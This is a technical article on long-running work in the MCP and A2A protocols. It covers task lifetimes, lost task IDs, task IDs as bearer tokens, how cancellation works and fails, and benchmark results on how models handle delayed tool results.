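When the host asks again, the server may return error -32602, which covers both a task that never existed and one that the server has discarded. The error's message might distinguish the two, as in the specification's example "Task has expired", but the server chooses the wording. In either case, the client can't tell from the error whether the work finished. The programmer can rerun a test suite, but she should check the database before rerunning a migration.

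### How long the result stays available

In the extension, a task's time to live (TTL) starts when the server creates the task, so the client has the TTL minus the length of the job to collect the result. If a job takes 50 minutes and the TTL is one hour, the client has ten minutes. If it reconnects later than that, the result may be gone.

Time spent waiting for a person also counts toward the TTL. In the earlier example, the test run had a TTL of four hours, until 13:00, and needed another 80 minutes after the programmer approved the use of the staging database. She approved it at 10:05, so the run ended at 11:25 and her host had 95 minutes to collect the result. If she had approved it at 11:40, the run would have ended just as the TTL expired.

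Once the TTL has passed, the server may mark the task as failed and may delete it at any time. It doesn't have to do either, so a client should still check the task once before giving up on it. The server also isn't required to stop the work when the TTL ends. A slow migration could therefore be marked `failed` but still succeed in the database, and a client that then repeated it would run it twice.

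Unlike version 2025-11-25, the extension gives the client no way to request a TTL, so a programmer about to close her laptop for the weekend can't ask for more time through the protocol. However, the server may change the TTL during the task's life, so a server author can guarantee a fixed collection period. For example, when a job finishes after 50 minutes, the server can raise `ttlMs` to 89,400,000 (50 minutes plus 24 hours), which gives the client 24 hours to collect the result.

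A server can also set the TTL to null, which means unlimited. The result then stays available as long as the server keeps its data, but the operator has to store it, and anyone who obtains the task ID may be able to use that ID for just as long.

### A task that its client can't find

The client can ask again only if it has read the task ID at least once. Suppose the programmer's agent calls a tool that starts a long migration:

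1. The client sends the call.
2. The server creates the task, as it must before it replies, and the migration starts.
3. The server sends the reply with the task ID, and the connection breaks before the client reads it.
4. The client has no task ID and no result, so it sends the call again as a new request.
5. The server creates a second task while the first is still running.

This sequence is an inference from the extension's rules, which don't address the case. Only the server may generate task IDs, so the client can't know the ID in advance. There is no method for listing tasks, and `subscriptions/listen` works only with IDs the client already has. Because the server must create the task before replying, an ID the client has received always works, but the task exists even if its ID never arrives.

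The broken connection would not cancel the first task if the server had already sent its whole reply. In version 2026-07-28, closing a stream cancels a request, but the server would already treat this one as complete. The extension has its own method for cancelling a task, which requires the task ID.

Earlier designs gave the client a chance to recover. Bansal and Chang's original proposal let the client choose the ID, so it could ask about the task even if it had never received a reply. In version 2025-11-25, the client could resume the stream or, on servers that offered it, look the task up in the list. These features were dropped for separate reasons, which left the client with no way to recover. An A2A client can still use `ListTasks` to look for the task.

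Tasks still make the problem much rarer. If the two-hour suite runs as an ordinary call, a broken connection can lose the result at any point before it finishes, whereas a task is vulnerable only until the client has saved the ID, which may take about a second. That second matters most for work that nobody should run twice, and an operator who runs thousands of such jobs a day will eventually lose a connection during it.

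The harm also depends on what the server does next. If the first test run stops at 09:40 to ask about the staging database, no client will see the question, so the run waits until the server ends it and never reaches the dangerous step. A migration that asks for approval before it creates the task, as Chang and McCaffrey advise, lacks this safeguard.

A server's author can close the gap without changing the protocol, for example by returning the existing task instead of creating another when the same user has already started a run with the same arguments. The extension doesn't seem to forbid this, since a new task's first status need not be `working`. But a programmer who wants two runs of the same branch can't have them.

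Another option is to use two tools, one that returns a run ID without doing any work and one that takes that ID and starts the run. If the reply from the first tool is lost, the client asks for another ID, and the unused one does no harm. If the reply from the second is lost, the client sends the same ID again, and the server recognises it. The ID is a server-made handle of the kind that replaces sessions in the proposal *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026). This approach requires an extra call, and the model has to pass the ID along correctly.

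### Why the extension has no task list

A task list would let a client recover a lost ID, but on a server without a login it would also reveal the IDs that protect everyone's tasks. Version 2025-11-25 required any task a caller could read with `tasks/get` to appear in that caller's `tasks/list`. Since anyone who knows an ID can read the task on such a server, the list would have had to show every task to everyone. Sessions could have separated the callers, but they were unreliable even before version 2026-07-28 removed them. Alexander writes that after more than a year, clients still had not agreed on what a session meant.

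This argument applies only to servers that can't identify their callers. A company server where everyone logs in could list each person's tasks safely, as A2A agents do. The list was already optional in version 2025-11-25, so the extension could have kept it for servers like this. Removing it prevents careless server authors from exposing other people's tasks, but it also takes away the simplest recovery method from servers that could offer it safely. These servers can still provide an ordinary tool such as `list_my_runs`, but a host would not recognize it as a task list.

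### Who may use a task ID

The task ID matters more when there is no list of tasks. The extension allows a server to treat the ID as a bearer token, which gives access to whoever presents it. Someone with another person's task ID could then read the result, answer the task's questions or cancel it. If the task is waiting for approval to overwrite the staging database, a stranger with the ID could approve it.

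The extension therefore requires IDs that a third party can't guess. Numbering tasks 1041, 1042 and 1043 doesn't meet this requirement, because any caller can try the neighbouring numbers. The ID in the test-suite example is a UUID with 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, which is too many to guess. However, the specification sets no minimum length or number of random bits. Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) argues that an older kind of UUID, partly built from the time of creation, could pass as compliant even though it is easier to predict.

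Even a random task ID can leak. The client writes it to disk to recover, and over HTTP it also sends the ID in a header on every request about the task, where a load balancer may log it. Mindgard, a security firm, says the ID is also likely to leak through support tickets, pasted error messages and the model's context. Because recovery depends on copying the ID, the server should also check who is presenting it.

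Chang and McCaffrey's proposal requires this check on every request about a task. Mindgard found that the requirement is missing from the extension's published specification, which repeats the proposal's other three security points word for word. Developers are supposed to follow the specification, because a finished proposal is only a historical record. The project's list of conformance tests includes the requirement but marks it as impossible to test from the messages alone. The rule about unguessable IDs has the same mark but is in the specification, so Mindgard concludes that the omission was probably accidental.

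According to Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026), the firm reported the problem on 30 July 2026 and published it on 20 August. Mindgard sells security services, but anyone can check its main claim by comparing the two texts. In late November, the guide for server authors in the Model Context Protocol's introduction to tasks still had no step for checking who is making a request.

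The core protocol arguably covers this already, since it requires servers to validate access tokens and to return no data to unauthorized parties. Mindgard reads that rule as applying to whether a token was issued for this server, not to which tasks its holder may see. That reading is rather narrow, because another user's test results are surely data that an unauthorized party shouldn't receive. But a developer who follows only the tasks guide could easily miss that the rule applies to tasks, and the conformance tests wouldn't catch the mistake.

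Mindgard recommends binding each task to the user's identity as the server knows it, and applying the same check to subscriptions. Binding to the account also helps with recovery, because the programmer's access token may expire during a two-hour job, and she may get a new one when she logs in after a restart. If the server had tied the task to the old token, she could not retrieve her results.

Taken literally, Mindgard's advice to limit a task's lifetime to that of the credential would end every two-hour job halfway through if tokens last one hour. It makes more sense to end access when an administrator revokes the user's permission, and to continue it through ordinary token renewals.

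Mindgard also recommends returning the same error for a task that belongs to someone else as for one that doesn't exist. Otherwise, anyone who finds an old ID in a log could learn whether the task still exists. A server without logins can't check ownership, so the best it can do is use long random IDs, keep them out of its logs and set a TTL no longer than its users need.

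## Cancelling work already under way

A host that has saved a task ID can use it to stop the work as well as to find it again. Suppose the programmer notices at 09:20 that her agent is testing the branch release-3 instead of release-4, and presses stop. "Cancel" could then mean any of the following:

- The host stops waiting for the result.
- The server learns that it should stop.
- The tests stop running.
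- The server undoes what the tests have already done, such as overwriting the staging database.

None of these steps automatically causes the next. A host can stop waiting without notifying the server, a server can receive the cancellation and keep working, and interrupted tests can leave the staging database partly overwritten.

A caller can stop waiting at any time, and neither MCP nor A2A guarantees that cancelling undoes work already done. The rules differ in how the cancellation reaches the server, whether the server must act on it, and what the caller gets back.

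| Kind of work | How the server learns | Must the work stop? | What the caller gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP call over stdio, 2025-11-25 and 2026-07-28 | A cancellation notice | No, but the server should stop | Nothing |
| MCP call over HTTP, 2025-11-25 | A cancellation notice | No, but the server should stop | Nothing |
| MCP call over HTTP, 2026-07-28 | A closed response stream | No, but the server should stop | Nothing |
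| MCP task, 2025-11-25 | `tasks/cancel` | No, but the server should try to stop | The task, with status `cancelled` |
| MCP task, extension to 2026-07-28 | `tasks/cancel` | No, the server decides | An empty acknowledgement |
| A2A task | `CancelTask` | No, the agent can refuse | The task, or an error |

The tool's author is responsible for undoing any work done before a cancellation, and how to undo it depends on the work. If a migration runs as a single database transaction, the database discards the changes when the migration stops. A payment has to be refunded, which is a new operation that can itself fail, and a sent email can't be recalled.

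### Stopping an ordinary call

Over stdio, the client sends a notice that names the request and may give a reason:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/cancelled",
  "params": {
    "requestId": 1,
    "reason": "Wrong branch"
  }
}
```

Under the Model Context Protocol cancellation rules for version 2026-07-28, a server that receives a cancellation notice should stop the work, free the resources it was using and send no response to the request. The server may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. The notice has no ID, so the server doesn't reply to it, and the client receives nothing more whether the server stopped the work or ignored the notice.

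Over Streamable HTTP, the client cancels a request by closing its response stream. Hefner and Roth point out that this isn't possible over stdio because all requests share one channel. Closing that channel would end every other call too.

A closed stream can't carry a reason. Both sides should log the reasons for cancellations, but a server on HTTP has none to log.

Under the Model Context Protocol transport rules for version 2025-11-25, by contrast, a server should not treat a disconnection as cancellation. According to a Model Context Protocol proposal from that period, a client would treat even a deliberate disconnection by the server as a network failure and reconnect. If a disconnection had also meant cancellation, a server that closed a connection to save resources would have cancelled its own work.

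In version 2025-11-25 of the Model Context Protocol, either side could send a cancellation notice for a request it had made, so a server could withdraw a question it had put to the user. In version 2026-07-28, a server may send the notice only to end a subscription stream. If a task no longer needs an answer, the server leaves the question out of its next status reply.

### When a network fault stops the work

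The new rule for HTTP changes the outcome of only some events. Suppose the two-hour suite runs as an ordinary call over HTTP.

| Event | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer presses stop | The server should stop | The server should stop |
| The client's timeout expires | The server should stop | The server should stop |
| The Wi-Fi drops for a minute | The tests go on | The server should stop |
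| The host crashes | The tests go on | The server should stop |
| A proxy closes a quiet connection | The tests go on | The server should stop |

Timeouts cancelled work under both versions. The new version adds the cases in the last three rows, in which no person or program decided to stop the work.

Both versions get some cases wrong. Under the old rule, the tests kept running needlessly if the host crashed or if the programmer pressed stop while her connection was down, because the cancellation notice never arrived, wasting machine time. Under the new rule, a minute without Wi-Fi throws away up to two hours of testing, which wastes the programmer's time as well.

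But when a running tool is doing damage, such as deleting the wrong files, a server that stops as soon as it loses contact is safer than one that carries on. Neither default is good for the price migration that multiplies by 100. Stopping after 60% of the rows leaves a mixture of euros and cents, which is harder to repair than a migration that finished or never began.

Under the specification, a server "should" stop cancelled work as soon as practical but is not required to, so a database migration could finish the current table or even the whole job. The server cannot report this, because it must not send any further messages for a cancelled request. The client would have to check the database to find out.

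A server also can't apply the rule until it detects the disconnection. Some server software detects a closed connection only when it next tries to send something, and a proxy may keep its own connection to the server open after the client has gone. Progress notifications and comment lines help because they give the server something to send. It is less clear whether the rule covers a server that plans to reply with one JSON object. The Model Context Protocol transport page applies the rule to a closed SSE stream, which such a server never opens, while the cancellation page applies it to any client disconnect. Following the broader wording is the more cautious choice.

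Libraries hide most of the difference from developers. According to the Model Context Protocol migration guide, a program using version 2 of the TypeScript SDK aborts a request the same way on any connection. The SDK closes the stream on a 2026-07-28 HTTP connection and sends a cancellation notice on stdio and older connections. A developer who has written a custom transport has to declare that each request has its own stream. Otherwise the SDK presumably keeps sending notices, which a 2026-07-28 server over HTTP doesn't expect. The SDK also lets one server address serve both older and newer clients. When a connection drops, such a server has to keep an older client's call running but cancel a newer client's call.

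Tasks avoid the problem because a broken connection doesn't cancel them. Version 2026-07-28 therefore has two opposite defaults. If the programmer's laptop dies, a suite running as an ordinary call should stop, while one running as a task will continue until it finishes or something else stops it. The server chooses between these defaults when it decides whether to return a task, probably considering only how long it expects the job to take.

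### Cancelling a task

To stop a task, the client sends `tasks/cancel` with the task's ID. It must not use the cancellation notice, and closing a stream won't stop the task, because the request that created it has already ended. The code behind a host's stop button therefore has to check which kind of work is running. If it only aborts the open request, it will cancel one status check and leave the tests running.

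In the tasks extension, the official Model Context Protocol text requires the server to reply with an empty result. Nothing else is certain:

- The server decides whether and when to stop, and may decide not to.
- The status may stay `working` after the acknowledgement.
- The task may still end as `completed` if the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect.
- The client may delete everything it knows about the task as soon as it has sent the request, and it doesn't need to check the status again.

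The experimental version had a firmer reply. Under the Model Context Protocol's 2025-11-25 rules, the server had to set the task to `cancelled` before it replied, and the reply contained the task. But the server only had to attempt to stop the work, and the status had to remain `cancelled` even if the work ran to completion. A client could rely on the status being set, but couldn't tell from it whether the work had stopped. The programmer's host would have shown the run as cancelled while all 4,212 tests went on to finish.

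Chang and McCaffrey give two reasons for the change. First, a server has to read a task's state immediately to return it, but in many systems a separate worker decides later whether to honour the cancellation. The returned state would usually match what the next `tasks/get` shows. Second, they want clients to have only one way to read a task's state, so they define a cancellation as "a signal, not a state query". A server can record the request, reply immediately and let the worker find it.

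The extension allows the delay on the grounds that a client behaves the same whatever the outcome of the cancellation, since it can keep polling either way. This is true for the test suite, but not when the client's next step depends on the work having stopped. Suppose an agent notices a mistake in a migration, cancels it and starts a corrected one. If the first is still running, both migrations will write to the same tables. The agent should wait for a terminal status before starting the second migration, but the extension doesn't require it to.

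The more serious objection is that the server need not stop and the client need not check whether it did, so both can follow the rules while the work continues unnoticed. The client may also discard the task's ID as soon as it sends the cancellation request, without waiting for a reply. If the network loses that request, the server keeps working and the client no longer has the ID it needs to try again. This is an inference from the rules, not a reported incident.

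The design makes sense for clients that have no use for the answer. A serverless function that is about to shut down shouldn't have to keep running to watch a job that no longer matters. Leaving the decision to the server is also reasonable, because the server has the information needed to determine whether the work can safely stop. For example, it may be better to finish a migration that is partway through a table.

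A refusal should be visible, though, and the extension has no dedicated way to report one. Outside these two protocols, the defence company Anduril has a task system that requires an explanation. If an agent already has the task, *CancelTask* sends the cancellation to that agent, which must either end the task or attach an error explaining why it can't. An MCP server can give similar information in the status message, for example "Cancellation received, finishing the current table", but it doesn't have to.

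A host with a user present can keep the task ID and continue polling until the task reaches a terminal status. With a 30-second interval, a server that needs two minutes to stop adds about four requests. The host should also limit how long it polls, since a server that ignores the cancellation may leave the task as `working` for hours.

A cancelled task also has no field for partial results. If the suite stops after 1,204 tests, three of which failed, the server has to put that into the status message or lose it. The 2025-11-25 version advised clients to fetch anything they needed before cancelling, because the server could delete a cancelled task immediately. That is still sensible advice, although an MCP task usually has nothing to fetch before it ends.

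### Cancelling an A2A task

A2A's method is `CancelTask`. According to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, an unofficial guide, it was `tasks/cancel` in version 0.3, the same name as MCP's method. MCP's extension returns an empty result, while Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents that `CancelTask` returns the task. This difference matters to anyone writing software that connects the two protocols.

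An A2A agent can also say no. The protocol's errors, in a copy of the specification by General Intelligence Systems, include these two:

- `TaskNotFoundError`, if the task doesn't exist or the caller may not access it
- `TaskNotCancelableError`, if the task is not in a state that allows cancellation

A finished task is the obvious example of one that can't be cancelled. madbomber, who wrote a third-party implementation, says the error means that the task is already in a terminal state. The definition is broader, so an agent could arguably also return the error for a running task that it can't safely interrupt. Either way, the caller learns at once that the cancellation failed, whereas an MCP client can find this out only by polling.

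If the cancellation succeeds, the task's state becomes `TASK_STATE_CANCELED`. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, the reference for an earlier form of the service, adds that if the agent supports cancellation, the client should expect no more updates for the task. The lack of updates doesn't show that the work has stopped. The city official who cancelled her scooter report could not tell whether the research agent had stopped or was still searching without reporting.

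According to *Cancel Agent Task* by Agno, which makes a framework for building agents, the returned `canceled` status acknowledges the intent to cancel but doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped. Some cancellations can record that intent before a run has even started. A client of an Agno agent can therefore conclude about as much from the returned task as from MCP's empty acknowledgement, although the task looks like a final answer. Other frameworks may wait for the worker to stop before they reply, and a client can't tell from the reply whether the framework waited.

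An A2A client can't look inside the agent, so it can check only the agent's effects on something they share, such as a database or a bill.

A bridge that offers an A2A agent as an MCP tool has to translate the agent's responses to cancellation requests. When the agent returns `TaskNotCancelableError`, the MCP server has already acknowledged the cancellation or is about to. The server can report the refusal only in the status message or by letting the task run to `completed`.

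### When the work finishes first

The programmer may cancel the tests just as they are finishing. The cancellation takes time to cross the network, so the tests may end before it reaches the server, or it may arrive while the last test is running and the server can't interrupt that test.

| Kind of work | The tests have just ended | The tests end despite the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCP call, 2026-07-28 | The client ignores or never receives the result | The server should not send the result |
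| MCP task, 2025-11-25 | Error -32602, and the task stays `completed` | The task stays `cancelled` |
| MCP task, extension | Probably an empty acknowledgement, and the task stays `completed` | The task may end as `completed` |
| A2A task | `TaskNotCancelableError` | The agent decides what to return |

A client that cancels an ordinary call loses the result. Over stdio, the client should ignore a response that arrives after it has cancelled, and over HTTP there is no stream left to carry one. This is harmless for a search, but if the call was a payment, the customer may have paid even though the request was cancelled.

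The extension handles cancellation best of the MCP designs, provided the client keeps polling. A client that polls again after a late cancellation gets `completed` and the full test results, which the programmer can still read. Under the 2025-11-25 rules, the same run would show as `cancelled` even though it finished. The extension doesn't specify how a server should reply when a client cancels a task that has already ended. It recommends errors for unknown tasks, so the natural reading seems to be that a known task gets an acknowledgement.

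Approvals and cancellations can also arrive out of order. Suppose the programmer approves overwriting the staging database at 10:05, sees that the branch is wrong and immediately presses stop. Her host sends a `tasks/update` and then a `tasks/cancel`. Over HTTP these are separate requests, so the cancellation may arrive first.

If the cancellation takes effect first, the question is no longer open, and the server should ignore the approval. If the approval takes effect first, the integration tests may already be writing to the database when the worker learns of the cancellation. Both requests get the same empty reply in either case, so the host can't tell from the replies which took effect first. A later status of `cancelled` doesn't show the order either, since the server could have cancelled the task just after the writing began. The programmer has to check the database.

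A server can make this much less likely by checking the task's record for a cancellation just before each dangerous step, such as overwriting a database. Neither protocol requires this check, but it adds only one read.

The cancellation rules also recommend that an application show the user when a cancellation has been *requested*. "Stopping" is accurate as soon as the user presses the button, but "Stopped" is accurate only after the operation reaches a terminal status, and may not be accurate even then. This recommendation doesn't ensure that the hosts people use provide a stop command that works.

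### Passing a cancellation down

The work often happens outside the MCP server. The test server, for example, starts a job on a build system, which runs the tests on other machines, while the server only waits and reports. To stop the tests, the server has to pass the cancellation on to the build system.

The official C# kit for MCP shows how far a library can take this. It gives each tool a cancellation token, an object that the tool's code can watch. When a `tasks/cancel` arrives, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the kit, two things happen in order:

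1. The kit sets the task's status to `cancelled` in its store, unless the task has already ended.
2. The kit signals the token, so that the tool can stop and clean up.

Because of this order, the status changes before the tool can detect the cancellation, and a tool that never checks its token runs to the end. The kit also requires a task to keep any terminal status it reaches, so that a late cancellation can't overwrite a result. The same rule prevents a late result from replacing `cancelled`. The extension would let a task that finishes after being cancelled end as `completed`, but with this kit it stays `cancelled` and the test results are lost, much as they were under the 2025-11-25 rules.

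Even a tool that does watch its token can stop the wrong thing. The tool spends its two hours in a loop that asks the build system whether the job has finished. The token interrupts that loop, and the job carries on. The author has to cancel the job explicitly, roughly like this (`build` stands for an invented client library for the build system):

```csharp
var jobId = await build.StartAsync(branch, CancellationToken.None);
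try
{
    return await build.WaitAsync(jobId, token);
}
catch (OperationCanceledException)
{
    await build.CancelAsync(jobId, CancellationToken.None);
    throw;
}
```

The code passes the token only to the waiting step. If `StartAsync` received it, a cancellation could interrupt the tool after the build system had started the job but before the tool had the job's ID, and nobody could cancel the job. `CancelAsync` can't use the token either, because the token is already cancelled, so the call might end before sending anything. If `CancelAsync` fails because the build system is unreachable, the tests continue, and the tool can't correct the task's status, which has been `cancelled` since the first step.

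A developer who wants `cancelled` to mean that the tests have stopped can write the task handling by hand instead of using the kit's store. The server would acknowledge the cancellation, cancel the job, and leave the task as `working` until the build system confirms that the job has stopped. The extension allows this, but the developer would also have to handle the other task methods by hand.

Cancellation can also fail when a service runs on several machines. The token is an object in the memory of the machine running the tool, so a cancellation that reaches another machine would change the shared record but might never reach the tool. The kit requires a custom store to pass answers to questions back to the machine that asked them, but it has no such rule for cancellations. A load balancer can use the header that carries the task ID to send the request to the right machine. Otherwise, the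 developer has to build a way to pass the cancellation to that machine.

According to the TypeScript kit's migration guide, the kit will not send any method that begins with `tasks/` on a 2026-07-28 connection, because that version of the core protocol no longer contains them. These methods include `tasks/cancel`, so a host built on the kit would need another library or its own code to cancel a task under the extension.

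The Model Context Protocol introduction to tasks recommends them for servers that wrap an outside job system. It advises server authors to create the task together with the job and resolve it when the job ends. It also asks them to acknowledge cancellations and honour them when possible, but its cancellation advice doesn't mention the outside job. An author could follow every step and still leave the tests running on the build system at the team's expense.

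A cancellation is more likely to get lost in a longer chain. Suppose an MCP server hands the scooter report to an A2A research agent, which hands the searches to another agent, which uses a background job at a model provider. To stop everything, each of the three must have saved the ID of the work it handed on, and must send a cancellation in a different format that the next one honours. If each step did this correctly nine times in ten, the cancellation would reach the last job about 73% of the time. Even then, the job may not stop. One user of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud saw a cancelled background job finish anyway.

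Neither MCP nor A2A gives the caller a way to bypass an intermediate agent and cancel the work it has delegated. An MCP task has no field for work it has started elsewhere, and an A2A agent doesn't have to reveal which other agents it is using. If the research agent stops without telling the search agent, the city official sees a cancelled report but has no ID with which to stop the searches. A sub-agent that only reads web pages would then waste money, but one that can send emails could keep contacting other cities after the official has been told that the work is over.

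Ordinary HTTP calls have one advantage over tasks when an MCP server calls a second MCP server. Suppose the first server crashes during a call under version 2026-07-28. Its connections normally close, and the second server must treat that as a cancellation. The cancellation passes down the chain without anyone having saved an ID or written a handler. With tasks, the first server has to be running and remember the second task's ID to pass on a cancellation. Because a task survives a dropped connection, a test run started as a task can continue even after it has been orphaned.

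The best protection against orphaned jobs is to give each outside job its own time limit when the server starts it, because the limit works even if a cancellation never arrives. A two-hour test suite might get a limit of 150 minutes, so that the build system ends it if it runs longer, whatever has happened to the server or the host. A short limit that the server keeps renewing is safer for work that does harm while it runs. If a search agent's limit is five minutes and its caller must keep extending it, the agent stops within five minutes of losing its caller.

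## How models behave while a tool is still running

While the two-hour test suite runs, the host also has to decide what the model does. A task ID doesn't settle this, because the model's own interface is synchronous. In standard tool use, each call's result must directly follow the call in the conversation (Feng, Mao and colleagues, *Concurrency without Model Changes*, 2026). The host therefore has to wait for the real result or put something else in its place before the model can continue.

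### Block, continue or end the turn

| The host's choice | What the model reads | Model turns the wait requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the model | Nothing until 11:00, then the test results | None | The agent is idle for two hours |
| Let the model continue | A placeholder at 09:00, the results later | None beyond its other work | The model acts on results that don't exist yet |
| End the turn and wake the model later | A placeholder at 09:00, the results in a new turn | One, to end the turn | The host never starts the new turn |

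Blocking is the easiest approach to build, because the client library can do the polling. To the model, the two-hour suite then looks the same as the one-second weather lookup. But if the programmer types a question at 09:20, the model can't answer it before 11:00 unless the host interrupts the wait.

If the model continues, it can draft the release notes while the tests run. It often runs out of work that doesn't depend on the tests, and then it has to end its turn. Between turns the model does nothing. It has no clock, so it can tell that two hours have passed only if the host writes the time into the conversation.

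MCP lets the host choose how to present tasks to users. Version 2025-11-25 explicitly leaves this open, and the extension to version 2026-07-28 requires no particular method. The server can't determine from the polls which method the host has chosen.

### The placeholder

Version 2025-11-25 did give the server a way to help. It could attach a text to the reply that creates a task, for the host to pass to the model as an immediate tool result. For the test suite, the reply might have looked like this (the values are invented):

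```json
{
  "task": {
    "taskId": "c41f0a7e-52d8-4b1e-9a36-7d20e8f5b913",
    "status": "working",
    "createdAt": "2026-01-12T09:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-01-12T09:00:00Z",
    "ttl": 14400000
  },
  "_meta": {
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/model-immediate-response":
      "Tests on release-4 have started and take about two hours. There are no results yet."
  }
}
```

The key was optional, and if the server omitted it, a host could use its own message. In the Model Context Protocol, this guidance was non-binding and provisional.

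A June 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol tasks extension drops this key, and Chang and McCaffrey don't mention the key in their proposal or explain why it was dropped. The closest substitute is the status message, which a host may show to the model.

When a host writes one generic placeholder for every tool, the model loses some useful information. For example, whoever wrote a server that runs tests knows that the suite takes two hours and that nothing else should touch the staging database during the integration tests, but the generic placeholder includes neither fact. If the model receives only "The operation is in progress", it has no guidance on whether to wait, carry on or call the tool again.

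A useful placeholder would state which tool is running and with which arguments, that no result exists yet, and that the host will deliver the result without being asked. It should also name anything the model must leave alone until then. Under version 2026-07-28, the host can take the tool name and arguments from the call itself, and the things to leave alone from the status message if it happens to include them.

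### What Amazon saw

Bansal and Chang describe two cases where the model had to manage a job itself, using the split tools that servers relied on before tasks were introduced. Both are Amazon's own accounts, from a proposal that argues for tasks, and they give no counts or model names.

Tools that upgrade old code across many repositories can take hours to run. Developers had split each job between two tools, one to create it and one to fetch it. One team then had to track down a fault in which the model made up job names if it hadn't listed the existing jobs first. Checking a large set of tools for this fault was slow and error-prone.

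A task avoids this fault because the host's code stores the ID, so the model never has to reproduce it. The fault can still occur with the explicit handles that replaced sessions, because the model has to copy them correctly.

The second case is a research tool, also split in two. The agent called the report-fetching tool once, found the report unfinished, wrote that it was "waiting", and ended its turn. But the host would run the model again only when the user sent another message, so a finished report could sit on the server until then. The server's operator also couldn't predict when the agent would come back, which made it hard to decide how long to keep the report.

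Adding a `wait` tool gets around the problem but effectively blocks the model, which can't do anything else while it waits. Tasks solve only part of the problem. Bansal and Chang say their proposal covers the whole case except notifying the model, which they call "a host application concern". If a host polled correctly but never started a new turn, the programmer would still hear nothing.

### What polling by the model costs

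A model that checks on the job itself has to read the conversation again at every check. Suppose the programmer's agent has built up a context of 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and checks once a minute for two hours:

120 checks × 100,000 tokens = 12,000,000 input tokens

Each check also lengthens the conversation. If a check and its answer add 100 tokens, the model reads another 714,000 tokens over the 120 checks, or about 6% more.

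| Who checks | Model turns | Input tokens, with a context of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The model, every minute | 120 | 12 million |
| The model, every five minutes | 24 | 2.4 million |
| The model, with a `wait` tool that returns every ten minutes | 12 | 1.2 million |
| The host, which wakes the model once | 1 | 100,000 |

These figures don't account for caching. Model providers commonly charge less for text they have recently processed. If repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, the 12 million tokens would cost the same as 1.2 million at full price, which is still twelve times the full-price cost of the single wake-up. Caching also doesn't stop the context from filling up with 120 nearly identical answers.

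### Models juggling delayed results

Two experiments from 2026 tested how well models work while results are outstanding, and their results point in different directions.

In *AsyncTool*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models several tasks at once. They took 358 tasks from two existing tests of tool use, corrected them by hand, and combined them into 712 cases of two or three independent tasks. Within a task, each call depends on the one before. When the model calls a tool, the simulated environment returns a message that the result isn't available yet. A good model then works on another task and goes back to the first when its result has arrived.

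A case counts as correct only if, in every task, the model makes the expected calls and leaves the simulated systems in the right final state. The table gives scores for five of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Single tasks right | Cases with the expected calls | Cases with the right final state | Cases right in both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67 | 39 | 65 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 34 | 54 | 32 |
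| GPT-5 | 61 | 33 | 58 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 56 | 33 | 49 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29 | 11 | 29 | 11 |

GPT-4.1 had the best score, 38%, which is low partly because of the scoring. If a model gets each task right 67% of the time and the failures are independent, it gets two out of two right 45% of the time and three out of three 30% of the time, which is about what GPT-4.1 managed. The comparison of calls is also strict. GPT-4.1 reached the right final state in 65% of cases, including many that were scored as failures. However, a task that only looks something up can end in the right state whatever the model does.

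Weaker models made the next call in a task without waiting for the result it depended on, and sometimes made up the call's arguments based on an assumed result. Some used a tool from the wrong task, such as a flight-booking tool during data processing, and rarely recovered. Small models also tended to start with the task presented last and neglect the earlier ones, but this error almost disappeared in models with around 70 billion parameters.

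Switching between tasks frequently did not by itself improve scores. Some small models switched constantly and still scored badly because they lost track of which results they had. Shi and colleagues also report that models did worse when results were delayed than when they arrived immediately, by an amount that varied between models. They tested no models released in 2026, so current ones may handle delays better.

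Feng and colleagues take much of the bookkeeping away from the model. Their software, AsyncFC, sits between the model and its tools. Suppose an agent has to fetch a customer's address and then order a delivery to it:

1. The model calls the address tool. AsyncFC starts it and immediately returns a placeholder with an identifier, which programmers call a future.
2. The model orders the delivery and gives the identifier where the address should go.
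3. AsyncFC holds the order until the address has arrived, fills it in, and then runs the order.
4. Before the model's next turn, AsyncFC adds the finished results to the conversation, each with its identifier.

If the model can't continue without the actual value, it calls a function that waits for it. By default, AsyncFC runs the tools one at a time, in the order the model called them. It runs two at once only if a developer has declared what each tool reads and writes, and the declarations show that the tools don't conflict. If the address lookup fails, AsyncFC cancels the order that depends on it, tells the model why, and leaves unrelated calls running.

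The models needed no retraining, unlike many earlier systems that let a model write on while its calls were running. In four of the tests, accuracy hardly moved:

| Test | Model | Accuracy with ordinary calls | Accuracy with AsyncFC | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.0% | 79.3% | 1.40× |
| 150 tool-use tasks, 10-second delay | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 65.3% | 1.17× |
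| 31 pairs of web-search tasks | GPT-4o | 54.8% | 53.2% | 1.26× |
| 50 pairs of multi-step questions | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 75.0% | 1.24× |

The first difference is one bug out of 300, and the third is one search task out of 62. None of the accuracy differences is statistically significant.

The two experiments are compatible because they gave the model different jobs. In AsyncTool, the model has to remember that a result is missing and work out which calls depend on it. In AsyncFC, a program enforces the order of calls, and a model that needs an unknown address can use an identifier instead of inventing one. The tasks and most of the models also differ, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from who tracks missing results and dependencies. The comparison still suggests that a host should track dependencies in code where it can.

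Neither experiment involved a wait close to two hours. Feng and colleagues simulated slow tools with delays of five or ten seconds, and the real tools they used are mostly quick. A model that handles a placeholder well for a few turns may lose track of it after a hundred.

They also give a formula for the most that overlapping can save. Let T_LLM be the time the model spends writing, T_tool the total running time of all tools, and T_cp the running time of the longest chain of calls that must follow one another. The greatest possible speedup is

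(T_LLM + T_tool) / max(T_LLM, T_cp)

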